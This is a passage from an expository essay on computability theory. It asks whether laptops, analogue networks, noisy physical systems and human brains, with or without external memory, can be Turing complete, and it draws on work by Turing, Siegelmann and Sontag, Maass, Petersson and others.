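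This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only Turing machines are idealised, but the two cases still differ. The dividing machine keeps only a remainder as it reads the digits of a number, so it never needs more than its seven states, however long the number is. Extra squares of tape, however, have to stay in place, keep their symbols and remain within reach of the head. Unlike a finite-state machine, a Turing machine with a finite tape therefore needs a way to add memory while it works.

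Akhlaghpour calls unbounded memory necessary but not sufficient for universality. The machine that adds 1 has unbounded memory but can only add 1. Using a lot of memory is not sufficient either. Blanchard and colleagues know exactly how much tape five-state machines can use before halting, but they list whether any of these machines is universal as an open question.

### The linear bounded automaton

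A *linear bounded automaton* falls between a finite-state machine and a Turing machine because its memory grows, but only with the length of its input. It is a Turing machine whose head must stay on the squares that hold the input, plus a marker at each end that it can read but not change. It can overwrite the input any number of times. The bracket checker that crosses symbols off is an example, because it never needs any other squares.

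| Machine | Memory for an input of n symbols | Can it check brackets of any depth? | Is there a general test for halting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | the same for every n | no | not needed, since it stops when the input ends |
| Linear bounded automaton | n squares | yes | yes |
| Turing machine | no limit | yes | no |

A finite-state machine becomes more powerful if it can change the symbols of its input as well as move back and forth over them. Rabin and Scott showed in 1959 that moving back and forth alone adds no power.

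Some authors recommend the linear bounded automaton as a more realistic model of a computer than the Turing machine, because it does not assume unlimited tape. It is still an idealisation, because its memory is as long as its input and the input can be any length.

A linear bounded automaton is not Turing complete, for the same reason as the ten-square machine. With k states, m symbols and an input of length n, it has at most k × (n + 2) × mⁿ configurations, counting the two end markers as head positions. If it runs for more steps than that, it will never stop.

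A Turing machine can answer some questions that no linear bounded automaton can. For example, if all the automata that take strings of 0s and 1s as input are numbered, one such question is whether automaton i fails to answer "yes" when its input is i. A Turing machine can always find out by running automaton i until the automaton either answers or has taken more steps than it has possible configurations, which means it is stuck in a loop. If some linear bounded automaton, number j, could answer this question correctly for every i, then on input j it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it does not answer "yes", which is impossible.

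It is debatable whether a linear bounded automaton satisfies Akhlaghpour's condition. Its description does not name a number of squares, but it does give a rule for working out the limit from the input. Turing completeness also excludes rules of this kind, even those that allow n² squares for an input of length n, or 2ⁿ, or as many as a tower of n 10s. If a Turing machine can compute the limit from the input, it can also compute the greatest possible number of configurations, and so it can decide whether the limited machine halts.

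## Why a finite physical system falls short

Proofs about Turing machines and linear bounded automata are proofs about mathematical objects. Showing that a physical object is not Turing complete also takes some facts about physics. For a laptop, the argument runs as follows:

1. A laptop has only finitely many distinguishable states.
2. An object with only finitely many distinguishable states is at most a finite-state machine.
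3. No finite-state machine is Turing complete.

It follows that no laptop is Turing complete. The claim about finite-state machines follows from the proof that a fixed memory is not enough. The two claims about physical objects are easier to challenge, because an analogue device, which uses continuously varying quantities such as voltages, seems to have infinitely many states, and a system that keeps adding storage seems to outgrow every finite-state machine.

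### The states of a laptop

A laptop with a one-terabyte drive and 16 gigabytes of working memory stores about 8.1 trillion bits, so it has 2 to the power of 8.1 trillion possible states, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states. He explained that the number is so large because the store serves the same purpose as a human clerk's paper, and must be able to hold anything the clerk might have written. There are 10^150,000 ways to fill a hundred sheets with 50 lines of 30 digits each, about as many as the states of three Manchester machines put together. He added that if the clerk does some of the work mentally, part of the store corresponds to the clerk's memory. On Dresner's reading, the tape of Turing's 1936 machine represented only the clerk's notebook.

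Whether a limit of this size matters depends on the task. Checking brackets takes only a count, and 100 bits are enough to count to 10³⁰. Comparing two strings takes far more memory. Suppose a laptop receives two long strings of bits, one after the other, and has to determine whether they are the same. If the first string has more bits than the laptop can store, the pigeonhole principle applies again: two different first strings must leave the laptop in the same state, so it cannot distinguish them. At a billion bits per second, a laptop would reach this point in a little over two hours.

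### Storing a tape in one number

Counting bits assumes that each part of the laptop is either on or off. Turing called this a convenient fiction, because a real switch passes through intermediate positions and "Everything really moves continuously". If a voltage can take any value in a range, a single wire has infinitely many possible states, but they add memory only if a device can use them to store information.

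Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that an idealised device could. Their networks have a fixed number of units, each holding a number between 0 and 1. At every tick of a clock, each unit adds up the values of all the units, multiplied by fixed weights, and then adds a constant. It passes the total through a function σ that cuts off anything outside the permitted range:

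σ(x) = 0 if x < 0, x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 if x > 1

The network splits the Turing machine's tape into two stacks. One holds the squares to the left of the head, and the other holds the square under the head and everything to its right. In both, the square nearest the head is on top. To move the head one square to the right, the network moves the top symbol from the right stack to the left one.

Each stack is a single number written in base 4, with the top symbol as the first digit after the point. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. An empty stack is the number 0. If q is the value of a stack and b is a symbol, the network needs only four calculations:

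| Operation | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) |
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| Remove the top symbol b | 4q − 2b − 1 |
| Put the symbol b on top | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 |

Take the machine that adds 1, two steps into its run on 1011, when the tape is 10(1)1. Reading outwards from the head, the left stack holds 0 and then 1, which is 0.13 in base 4, or 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. The right stack holds 1 and 1, which is 0.33 in base 4, or 0.9375. The next step leaves the symbol alone and moves the head to the right:

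- Reading the top of the right stack gives σ(3.75 − 2) = 1.
- Removing that 1 leaves 3.75 − 2 − 1 = 0.75, or 0.3 in base 4.
- Putting it on the left stack gives 0.4375/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.859375, or 0.313 in base 4.

The left stack now holds 1, 0, 1 and the right stack holds 1, so the tape is 101(1), as it should be.

The unused digits leave a gap between the stack values for the two symbols. A stack with 0 on top has a value between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, so a single use of σ can tell them apart. In ordinary binary, 0.0111 and 0.1000 have different first digits but almost the same value.

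The network also has to choose among these operations, although its units can only add. For example, it should remove the top symbol only when a control signal c is 1, and leave the stack alone when c is 0. This expression does both:

σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

When c is 1, the left-hand term is 4q − 2b − 1 and the right-hand term is 0. When c is 0, the left-hand term is 0 and the right-hand term is q. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine.

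All the unbounded memory is in the digits. If the units use an on-or-off threshold instead of σ, the same network is only a finite-state machine. If the weights can be any real numbers, not just fractions, the networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, because a weight with infinitely many digits can hold infinitely many answers, though somebody would have to put them there first.

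Physical quantities don't have that many usable digits. Suppose a stack's value were stored as the charge on a one-picofarad capacitor, with one volt representing the number 1. One volt corresponds to about six million electrons, so by the twelfth symbol the difference between a 0 and a 1 would be less than one electron. Akhlaghpour puts the realistic capacity of this method at less than a few dozen bits. Errors also grow, because removing a symbol multiplies both the value and any error in it by 4. After ten removals, an error of one part in a million is as large as the whole range.

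### Moore's conjecture

Siegelmann and Sontag's network is a finite-dimensional system, meaning that a fixed number of continuous quantities describes its state. Moore (1998), in *Finite-Dimensional Analog Computers*, reviewed the computing power of such systems and made several conjectures about how smooth and robust to noise they can be while remaining powerful. According to Akhlaghpour, Moore conjectured that no *structurally stable* finite-dimensional system can perform universal computation. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change in its equations leaves its overall behaviour the same. No real device follows its intended equations exactly, so Moore thought this a reasonable test of whether engineers could build a system or nature could contain it. Akhlaghpour also reports that every finite-dimensional system that anyone had shown to simulate Turing machines failed the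 test.

Moore also conjectured that no analytic function (a very smooth kind) on a compact space (a bounded one that includes its edges) could simulate a universal machine. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) disproved this with a construction on a 17-dimensional sphere, but left open the conjecture about structural stability.

Cotler and Rezchikov proved a version of that conjecture. They showed that a class of chaotic systems cannot robustly simulate a universal machine. This class includes every structurally stable system, at least among those that repeatedly apply a smooth, reversible map. Their proof uses the fact that a universal machine can keep any number of different configurations unchanged for ever. To imitate this despite small errors, a continuous system needs a separate region for each configuration, and it must keep returning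 to that region. But a structurally stable system has only finitely many sets on which its long-run behaviour settles. Each region must contain at least one whole set, so the number of configurations the system can keep is limited.

A different argument applies to systems that preserve volume, as friction-free mechanical systems do. A universal machine can count 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, so the system needs an endless series of separate regions and must carry each one into the next. If the total volume is finite, the regions have to shrink, but a system that preserves volume cannot shrink them.

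Other finite-dimensional systems can be universal. Cotler and Rezchikov describe a smooth map of a disc that simulates a universal machine and tolerates some error at every step, although the tolerance shrinks towards zero in parts of the disc. They conjecture that typical smooth systems cannot do this, but have proved it only under strong assumptions.

Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family*, measured how rare universality is in one well-known family of systems. Each member applies the rule

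f(x) = ax(1 − x)

again and again, starting from x = 0.5, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 4, like the setting of a dial. An observer writes down 1 whenever the result is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With a = 3.5, the results are 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 and 0.501 (rounded), after which they nearly repeat, so the observer writes 1011 over and over. An input to this "computer" is a question about whether a certain string ever appears in the sequence. Rojas and Yampolsky count a setting as Turing complete if these questions are as hard as the halting problem.

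They proved that a Turing complete setting exists, but also that for almost every value of a, a computer that can look up the digits of a can answer all the questions in polynomial time. The exceptions have a total length of zero, so a value chosen at random has zero probability of being one. Choosing a Turing complete setting on purpose would require infinite precision, because almost all the values around it, however close, are not Turing complete.

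### What noise does to analogue memory

Noise limits memory even if the equations are exactly right. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied systems whose rules determine the next state at each step, after which noise shifts that state at random. They required the final answer to be right more than half the time by some fixed margin, for inputs of every length. They proved that if the possible states lie in a bounded region and the noise meets a mild smoothness condition, the system can recognise only what a finite-state machine can. This holds however weak the noise is, even with unlimited time and infinitely precise weights. The theorem covers Siegelmann and Sontag's networks as well as models of neurons that signal with brief pulses.

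Noise turns each state of a physical system into a spread of probable states. If two states have nearly the same spread, they lead to nearly the same answers, so the system cannot use the difference between them as memory. A bounded region has room for only finitely many spreads that differ enough to be used this way. For any finite-state machine, however, some network can still do the same job without error as long as the noise stays below a certain level.

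Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is even more damaging. The curve never reaches zero, so a very large jump is always possible, though extremely unlikely. Under this noise, a network's answer about any string over a certain length can depend only on the last few symbols. It cannot reliably detect whether a long string began with 0 or find the remainder when a long number is divided by 7, which depends on every digit.

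Engineers usually assume that the electrical noise in transistors is Gaussian too. If so, a laptop is not even equivalent to the seven-state dividing machine, because an error will eventually corrupt the remainder if the number is long enough. Extra copies of each component make such errors rarer, but Maass and Orponen point out that they cannot reduce the probability to zero. This is why the argument about the laptop needs the words "at most" in "at most a finite-state machine". It also supports Akhlaghpour's point that finite-state machines are also idealisations.

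### The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, turn these results into a general principle. They define a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one moment to the next:

M = max I(Xₜ ; Xₜ₊₁)

Here Xₜ is the state at time t, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits you can learn about one state from the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the state at time t. For a system with N states, M is at most log₂ N, which is how Turing measured storage capacity. For a system whose state is a point on a line of length 1, with noise of size ε, M is about log₂(1/ε). Noise of one part in a thousand leaves about 10 bits of memory, and noise of one part in a billion about 30, so making the device a million times more precise adds only about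 20 bits. A network of 1,058 units, each with noise of one part in a thousand, would have roughly 10,000 bits of memory, however many digits its equations require.

According to the thesis, a physical system with memory M can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with its tape limited to some fixed power of M, even if the system runs forever. Like the original Church–Turing thesis, the thesis is not a theorem. Braverman and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate the long-run statistics of bounded systems with a small amount of random noise. These statistics can be uncomputable without noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) adds a lower bound on the memory this calculation needs.

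Random or quantum behaviour does not make a finite system Turing complete. A machine with S bits of memory that makes random choices still moves among 2^S states, and a computer can calculate its long-run behaviour with memory limited to a fixed power of S. An ordinary computer can also simulate a quantum one with only a quadratic increase in memory. Braverman and colleagues mention a finite-dimensional system that computes universally despite noise, but its quantities can grow without limit, like a voltage with no maximum.

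If the noise in a real device never falls below some minimum, the device may pass through infinitely many states, but only finitely many of them are reliably distinguishable. Cotler and Rezchikov accept that every physical computer is in effect a finite-state machine. They object, however, to modelling continuous systems with the same amount of noise everywhere, because this turns them all into finite-state machines and hides the differences between them. They prefer to let the permitted error vary from state to state, which they consider more informative.

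### The Bekenstein bound and the observable universe

Engineers can reduce noise, so one might hope to keep adding memory by building better devices. Physics sets a limit on this as well. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981 from the study of black holes, limits the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

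Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Setting E = mc² for a mass m gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits times the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A two-kilogram laptop that fits inside a sphere of radius 20 centimetres can therefore hold no more than about 10⁴³ bits. This limit is finite, though it is about 10³⁰ times what the laptop actually stores.

A larger object could hold more. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and radiation, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. Both figures are far too small for the tape of the busy beaver machine that mxdys found, which has only six states.

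### Systems that add storage

The argument that a system with finitely many states is at most a finite-state machine depends on the set of states staying the same. It does for a laptop with its present storage, but the owner can plug in another drive when the first is full. Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in a computer with an unlimited store, because "we can imagine more and more being added as required".

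Turing relied on the same idea when he called digital computers universal in 1950. He meant that a computer with enough storage and speed and the right program can imitate any "discrete-state machine", a machine that jumps between clearly separate states. When he asked whether a particular computer could do well in his imitation game, he allowed engineers to increase its storage and speed. The Manchester machine, which stored 165,000 bits, would have needed more storage to be universal in this sense.

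Adding drives to a laptop is not quite enough to give it unlimited memory, because a computer that identifies each storage location by a 64-bit address can identify only 2⁶⁴ of them, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The owner could get round this limit by lining the drives up in a row and having the laptop switch only to the next or previous one. Similarly, a Turing machine's control can stay finite because it does not need to store the head's position on the tape.

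Some systems might add memory without outside help. Akhlaghpour distinguishes systems that build new components as they run from those that draw on a large reserve of idle components. He thinks the most promising candidates are DNA and RNA, whose chains of chemical units resemble symbols on a tape and can grow longer. In his model, enzymes cut and rejoin RNA at fixed distances from certain marker sequences, and these edits are enough to compute any computable function. Nobody has found a living cell that computes this way.

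If a system can keep growing, we can't infer that it is equivalent to a finite-state machine. At any moment, some finite-state machine has as many states as the system, but that machine will be too small once the system has grown. Noise does not prevent this kind of growth, because each new component can store a bit with a wide safety margin, whereas Siegelmann and Sontag's networks rely on ever finer digits.

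The remaining obstacle is the limited supply of additional memory. A cell has a limited stock of chemical units, and a laptop's owner has a limited stock of drives. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as observations suggest, matter beyond a certain distance can never be reached. The laptop and everything that could ever be added to it then form one very large finite system, and the argument applies to that system too.

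The argument therefore holds for a laptop with fixed storage, as long as "distinguishable" means distinguishable despite noise. For a laptop with a supply of new drives, it holds only because the universe would run out of material. With an endless supply of drives and the time to use them, the laptop's existing rules would make the combined system *strictly Turing complete*, meaning that it would meet the formal definition, including unbounded memory.

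## The brain on its own

Unlike a laptop, whose owner can keep adding drives, a brain has to fit inside a skull. People do grow new synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, but only within that space. An unaided brain therefore seems to be like a laptop with fixed storage, which is at most a finite-state machine. The first paper to apply Turing's theory to the brain reached the same conclusion.

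### McCulloch and Pitts's nets

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the brain as a net of very simple units that behave like logic gates. They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that time passes in equal ticks. In their model, a neuron fires if enough of the neurons that excite it fired one tick earlier and none of the neurons that inhibit it did.

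If a net's connections form no loops, a signal passes through it and disappears. Loops, which McCulloch and Pitts called circles, let activity continue indefinitely. In a ring of seven neurons, each exciting the next, a single pulse travels round for ever, and its position gives the number of ticks so far, modulo 7. McCulloch and Pitts also showed that circles can replace synapses that change, so learning makes no difference in principle.

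A net of N neurons has 2ᴺ possible firing patterns, and its current pattern and incoming signals determine the next one, so the net is a finite-state machine. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a net could match a Turing machine if it had a tape, sensors to scan the tape and motor nerves to move and mark it. They wrote that without a tape, a net with loops could compute some of the numbers that a Turing machine can, "but no others, and not all of them".

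In *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2004) points out that later authors often credit the 1943 paper with a proof that neural nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. McCulloch encouraged this misreading by leaving out the tape when he summarised the paper in a letter to a colleague. He and Pitts proved neither of their claims about Turing machines, although they called both "easily shown". The logician Stephen Kleene, who found their treatment of circles obscure, reworked the problem some years later and proved that the nets are equivalent to finite-state machines.

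### Levelt and van der Velde

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's theorem about approximating functions revived the larger claim in 1989. That year the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman wrote that, put simply, multilayer feedforward networks "are effectively Turing machines". Levelt (1990), in *Are multilayer feedforward networks effectively Turing Machines?*, objected that the theorem's measure of accuracy misses nearly all the mistakes a network could make.

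Willem Levelt, a psycholinguist, used a tiny language with four words: "John", "Peter", "went" and "and". He listed every string of these words in order of length and asked whether a network could identify the grammatical ones. The theorem measures a network's error by a weighted total, and the weights must have a finite sum. Levelt gave the first string a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If the permitted error is 0.01, a network that is right about the first seven strings can be wrong about all the others, because their combined weight is 1/128, or about 0.008. The seventh string is "John went", and the network can reject "Peter went", the tenth, without exceeding the permitted error.

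Equal weights would close this loophole, but infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity, so the theorem would not apply. Levelt concluded that the theorem shows only that, for any finite set of answers, some network can reproduce it. Theories of language try to explain why a grammar has no longest sentence, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

In 1993, van der Velde argued for modelling physical systems as finite-state machines. He was replying to Levelt, whom he understood to be saying that networks are only finite-state machines. If the brain is also a finite-state machine, it does not have unlimited productivity either. A model of what people actually do should reproduce their limits, and networks are good psychological models because they are finite.

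Van der Velde was right that brains are finite, but so is a laptop running a grammar program, so this gives no reason to prefer networks to other models. The networks in Hornik's theorem are also weaker than finite-state machines, because they keep nothing from one input to the next. Hadley (1999), in *Cognition and the Computational Power of Connectionist Networks*, saw more promise in recurrent networks, which have loops and can imitate any finite-state machine, but he doubted that any biologically realistic training would produce the right connections.

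### Petersson's two arguments

In *On the relevance of the neurobiological analogue of the finite-state architecture* (2005), the cognitive neuroscientist Karl Magnus Petersson gave two reasons for treating the brain as a finite-state machine. He first observed that all the standard machines, from finite-state machines up to Turing machines, have the same sort of control and differ in the memory available to it. Since the brain's short-term and long-term memory both appear to be finite, a finite-state machine can describe anything the brain does.

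This argument assumes that the brain has separate states to count, which Turing denied. In 1950 he wrote, "The nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine" (quoted in *Alan Turing and Neural Computation*). Neurons vary their firing rate, and a small change in the timing or size of a signal can make a large difference later.

Petersson's second argument allows for continuous states. It informally applies the idea behind Maass and Orponen's theorem on noisy networks to the brain. A brain's voltages and chemical concentrations stay within limits, so noise leaves it with only finitely many distinguishable states.

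Both arguments still apply to a brain that learns. Petersson describes learning as a second process that slowly changes the settings of the first, but noise limits the precision of those settings too, so the total remains finite. The weak point is his assumption that a fixed number of quantities describes the brain, which would be false if the brain stored information in molecules that grow.

Petersson continued this work with the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort. Their 2012 paper, *The neurobiology of syntax*, outlines a recurrent network of spiking neurons whose connections embody the grammar, so the brain has no separate list of grammatical rules.

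### The brain's capacity in numbers

Petersson's arguments work for any finite number of states. A rough estimate is still possible. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and some estimates are ten times higher. Larger synapses are stronger. In 2015 researchers at the Salk Institute and their colleagues, who had measured synapses in a tiny piece of rat brain, estimated that about 26 sizes are distinguishable, which amounts to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits per synapse. If human synapses are similar, the total is

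10¹⁴ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits

or about 59 terabytes, as much as 58 of the laptops described earlier. The number of possible states is 2 to that power, which has about 140 trillion digits.

The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out the pattern of connections and the brain's current activity. It could also be too high, because it assumes that the brain can set and read each synapse separately, which nobody has shown. But the total must be finite, because the Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a 1.4-kilogram brain inside a sphere of radius 10 centimetres, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴² bits.

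People can use very little of this capacity for temporary working storage. Psychologists commonly estimate that people can hold about four items in mind at once, and most adults can repeat back about seven random digits, or about 23 bits. Long-term memory holds far more, but people usually need effort or repetition to store an arbitrary string there, and they cannot overwrite it at will, as a Turing machine can overwrite a symbol on its tape. Much of what the synapses hold, such as vocabulary or the ability to do long division, resembles a Turing machine's control more than its tape.

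### Sentences inside sentences

Language can be used to test this limit, because some sentences are versions of the bracket problem in words. Petersson (2012) contrasts two rules for building strings. One replaces the symbol S with abS or ab, which gives ab, abab, ababab and so on. The other replaces S with aSb or ab, which gives ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A finite-state machine can recognise the first set of strings but not the second. Recognising the second set is the bracket problem, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one.

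English allows both patterns. "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" adds each clause at the end, so the listener can finish with one before the next begins. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) gives an example of the other pattern, "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". The listener has to keep the dog, the cat and the mouse in mind and then match them with three verbs in reverse order. The sentence is grammatical and describes the same events, but most people cannot follow it the first time they hear it.

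A single level of this nesting causes little trouble. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* gives the example "the Labrador which chased the poodle that was hiding barked", where the reader has to keep only "the Labrador" in mind until its verb arrives. In 2007 the linguist Fred Karlsson examined 119 sentences with more than one level of centre-embedding, from seven European languages. None of the written sentences had more than three levels, and even two levels were almost absent in speech.

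A finite-state machine with five states can check brackets nested up to three deep. Petersson remarks that finite-state machines can handle unlimited chains of clauses but only limited nesting, and that people show the same pattern. We can't tell from this pattern how the brain handles nesting, because a machine with a stack that held only three items would fail on the same sentences. Many linguists therefore attribute people's failures to limited memory rather than to their grammar.

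### A tape inside the brain

A look-up table and a laptop are both finite, but they are organised differently. The laptop can do more if it gets more memory, with no change to its program. A system can be called *Turing complete up to memory limits* if adding memory and time, and changing nothing else, would make it strictly Turing complete. Hadley, following the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, argues that ordinary neural networks lack this property, because adding units to a network changes its connection strengths and therefore the function it computes.

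In their 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and Adam King argued that animals need a memory they can write to and read from, like a computer's, and that changes in synapses do not obviously provide one. One of their examples is the desert ant, which searches for food along a winding path and then heads almost straight home, so it must keep a running total of its movements. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north needs to retrieve both numbers to work out that home is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. Gallistel and King argued that strengthening a synapse changes how a network responds but does not by itself store a number that the animal can retrieve for a later calculation.

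This is good evidence that ants store and reuse quantities, but weaker evidence for anything like a tape, because a finite-state machine can easily store two numbers of limited precision. Gallistel and King also left open what the physical memory is.

Akhlaghpour proposes RNA. The edits that enzymes make in his model carry out combinatory logic, a way of writing programs as strings of letters and brackets. One of its rules is

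K x y → x

which keeps the first item after K and deletes the second. Applied to K(ab)(cd), the rule leaves ab. Just one more rule, S x y z → x z (y z), is enough to make the system universal. To apply either rule, a machine has to find where each item ends, which means matching brackets. RNA can do this by folding. Complementary stretches of a strand stick together, and nested pairs of such stretches fold up like nested brackets, which brings the two ends of an item close together. This is why such simple enzymes are enough.

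The evidence that cells do this is circumstantial. Cells copy most of the human genome into RNA, but only about 1.74 per cent of the genome ends up in finished messenger RNA, and more than half of that does not code for protein. Akhlaghpour proposes that the rest contains programs and data. Biologists who regard most of it as junk estimate that at most 15 per cent of the genome has any function, and they would expect noisy copying to produce a large amount of unexplained RNA.

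### Tapes made of neurons

Akhlaghpour doubted that anyone had built a biologically plausible network with all the parts of a Turing machine, including memory whose size isn't limited by the network's description. Several groups have since tried to build one.

In 2020 the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou and his colleagues proposed a model of the brain built on *assemblies*, groups of neurons that fire together and stand for an object or idea. The model brain has several areas, each with n neurons joined by random synapses. At every step, only the k neurons with the strongest input fire in each area. When one neuron fires just after another, the synapse from the earlier to the later grows stronger. When the same stimulus recurs, the neurons that respond to it settle into a stable assembly. Papadimitriou and his colleagues showed that assemblies could hold a Turing machine's tape,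 but a program outside the model brain, with loops and conditional statements, had to switch the areas on and off.

Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2023), in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain*, call that program biologically implausible and replace it with neurons that inhibit or release whole areas. If activity in area A releases area B, and activity in B releases A, the two areas take turns without outside control. The model can learn any finite-state machine from sequences of stimuli that show its transitions. It can also be extended to a Turing machine, in which the connections between areas provide the layout of tape and head, and individual synapse strengths hold the symbols and the rule table.

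Dabagia and colleagues call the model Turing complete "within the constraints imposed by the parameters", which include the model's size. Their theorem about memorising sequences covers at most n/2k assemblies, where n is the number of neurons in an area and k is the number that fire at a time. With a million neurons and a thousand firing, the limit is 500 assemblies. A larger area would hold more, but the added neurons would have their own random synapses, and the brain would presumably have to learn the assemblies again. It is therefore unclear whether one could add memory to this model without changing anything else.

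*Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence* (2024) describes another construction, a network that implements a universal Turing machine using fast-changing synapses and two internal "mental actions". In simulations, several Turing machines took turns producing the network's input, and the network inferred which one was active by moving its attention to the memory location that encoded that machine. Here too, the design sets the number of memory locations.

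These models still need a way to carry out a long calculation one step at a time, although the brain works massively in parallel. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) suggest that each step is a burst of parallel processing, after which groups of neurons compete to select the next rule, much as they compete to select a movement. The chosen rule changes what is in memory, and the cycle repeats. This theory covers how the steps are controlled, but the memory needs a separate explanation.

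### Maps and cycles

The brain's navigation system has recently become a candidate for that memory. The hippocampus and the nearby entorhinal cortex contain cells that track an animal's position and replay past routes while it rests. Piccinini (2026), in *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal*, proves that idealised systems of this kind are Turing complete. In one construction, landmarks on a mental map serve as the squares of a tape. The animal imagines walking from landmark to landmark, reading and changing the label on each.

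Another construction uses no labels, only two markers, each on its own line of landmarks. Each marker's position represents a number, and the system can move a marker one landmark out, move it one back, or detect that it is at the start. A single marker can keep the count needed to check that brackets match. With two markers the system can simulate any Turing machine, but the markers may have to move extremely far. The standard method represents an input number a as 2ᵃ, so the input 40 puts a marker more than a trillion landmarks from the start.

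Piccinini's maps are unbounded. He claims that a map-based brain would not need a separate system of language-like symbols to reason symbolically, but he does not argue that any animal's brain implements a Turing machine.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) comes closest to describing a brain that is Turing complete up to memory limits. The memory in their model consists of rings, like the ring of seven neurons that McCulloch and Pitts could have built. Each ring advances one position at a time and eventually returns to its start. Rings of 3 and 4 positions that move together pass through 12 combinations before repeating. Rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions pass through 2,310, using only 28 units in total. He and Wu identify the rings with groups of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

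The combined position of the rings works like an address. To reverse the string ABC, the system moves the rings forward for each letter, storing A, B and C at positions 1, 2 and 3. It then looks up what it last stored at the present position, which is C, outputs it, and moves back one step at a time to find B and then A. The control receives only what was stored at a position, not the position itself, just as a Turing machine reads the symbol under the head without access to the number of the square. The same rules therefore work for strings of any length that the rings can cover.

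He and Wu prove that rings with no limit on their length would make the system equivalent to a Turing machine, if it could also take extra steps after the input ends. With finite rings, it behaves in exactly the same way until it has to look back further than the rings can distinguish. It then starts to confuse positions. For a random string of n bits and rings with L combinations, the expected accuracy of reversal is

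(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With 2,310 combinations and a string of 4,620 bits, that is 75 per cent. In one experiment, He and Wu trained a control on strings of at most five symbols. After they gave it larger rings, it reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

In these experiments, He and Wu designed the memory and trained only the control. Their hypothesis is that the memory's parts correspond to particular brain regions. The rings also solve only the problem of finding a place in memory. Twenty-eight units can distinguish 2,310 positions, but the brain must still store a separate record for each one. Most adults can repeat only about five random digits backwards, far fewer than even these small rings would allow. If the human brain does contain such a machine, something other than the rings limits it, most likely the difficulty of keeping the records intact.

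## The brain with pencil and paper

Most adults can repeat only about five digits backwards, but anyone with a pencil can reverse a list of thousands. Paper makes up for the brain's small working storage. In a 1948 report that appears in Turing's *The Essential Turing* (2004), he wrote that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". The argument behind this remark is the strongest case for calling people Turing complete:

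1. A person can follow a table of rules exactly.
2. At least one universal Turing machine has a table short enough for a person to use.
3. The person never runs out of paper or time.

The person and the paper together can therefore do anything a Turing machine can. This conclusion is only conditional, because nobody has the endless paper and time assumed in the third premise. A system is *Turing complete with external memory* if it becomes strictly Turing complete when given endless paper or other storage and the time to use it.

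Casares (2015) argues in *Syntax Evolution* that people can compute whatever a Turing machine can if they have all the external memory and time they need, because they can follow any finite set of well-defined rules. He writes that the memory and time conditions have nothing to do with people's "computing capacity". A weaker premise would be enough, because a person who can follow the table of one universal machine can treat every other machine's table as data on the paper.

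### Learning the rules

The smallest known universal Turing machine with four symbols has six states, and so at most 24 rules, far fewer than the 100 entries in the multiplication table many children learn. The clerk could also read the rules from a card instead of memorising them.

A short table makes the work slow, however. In Turing's code, the six rules of the machine that adds 1 take up about 70 characters. Turing's universal machine carries information one character at a time, so it has to go back and forth along the tape many times to imitate one step of that machine. If this takes thirty round trips of 100 squares each way, imitating one step takes 6,000 steps, or an hour and forty minutes at one step a second. The adding machine takes eight steps to add 1 to eleven, so imitating the whole calculation would take the clerk more than thirteen hours.

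In practice the clerk would skip the universal table and follow the adding machine's own rules, which takes eight seconds. The universal table matters only because it shows that one fixed control is enough for every task.

### Time, paper and finding one's place

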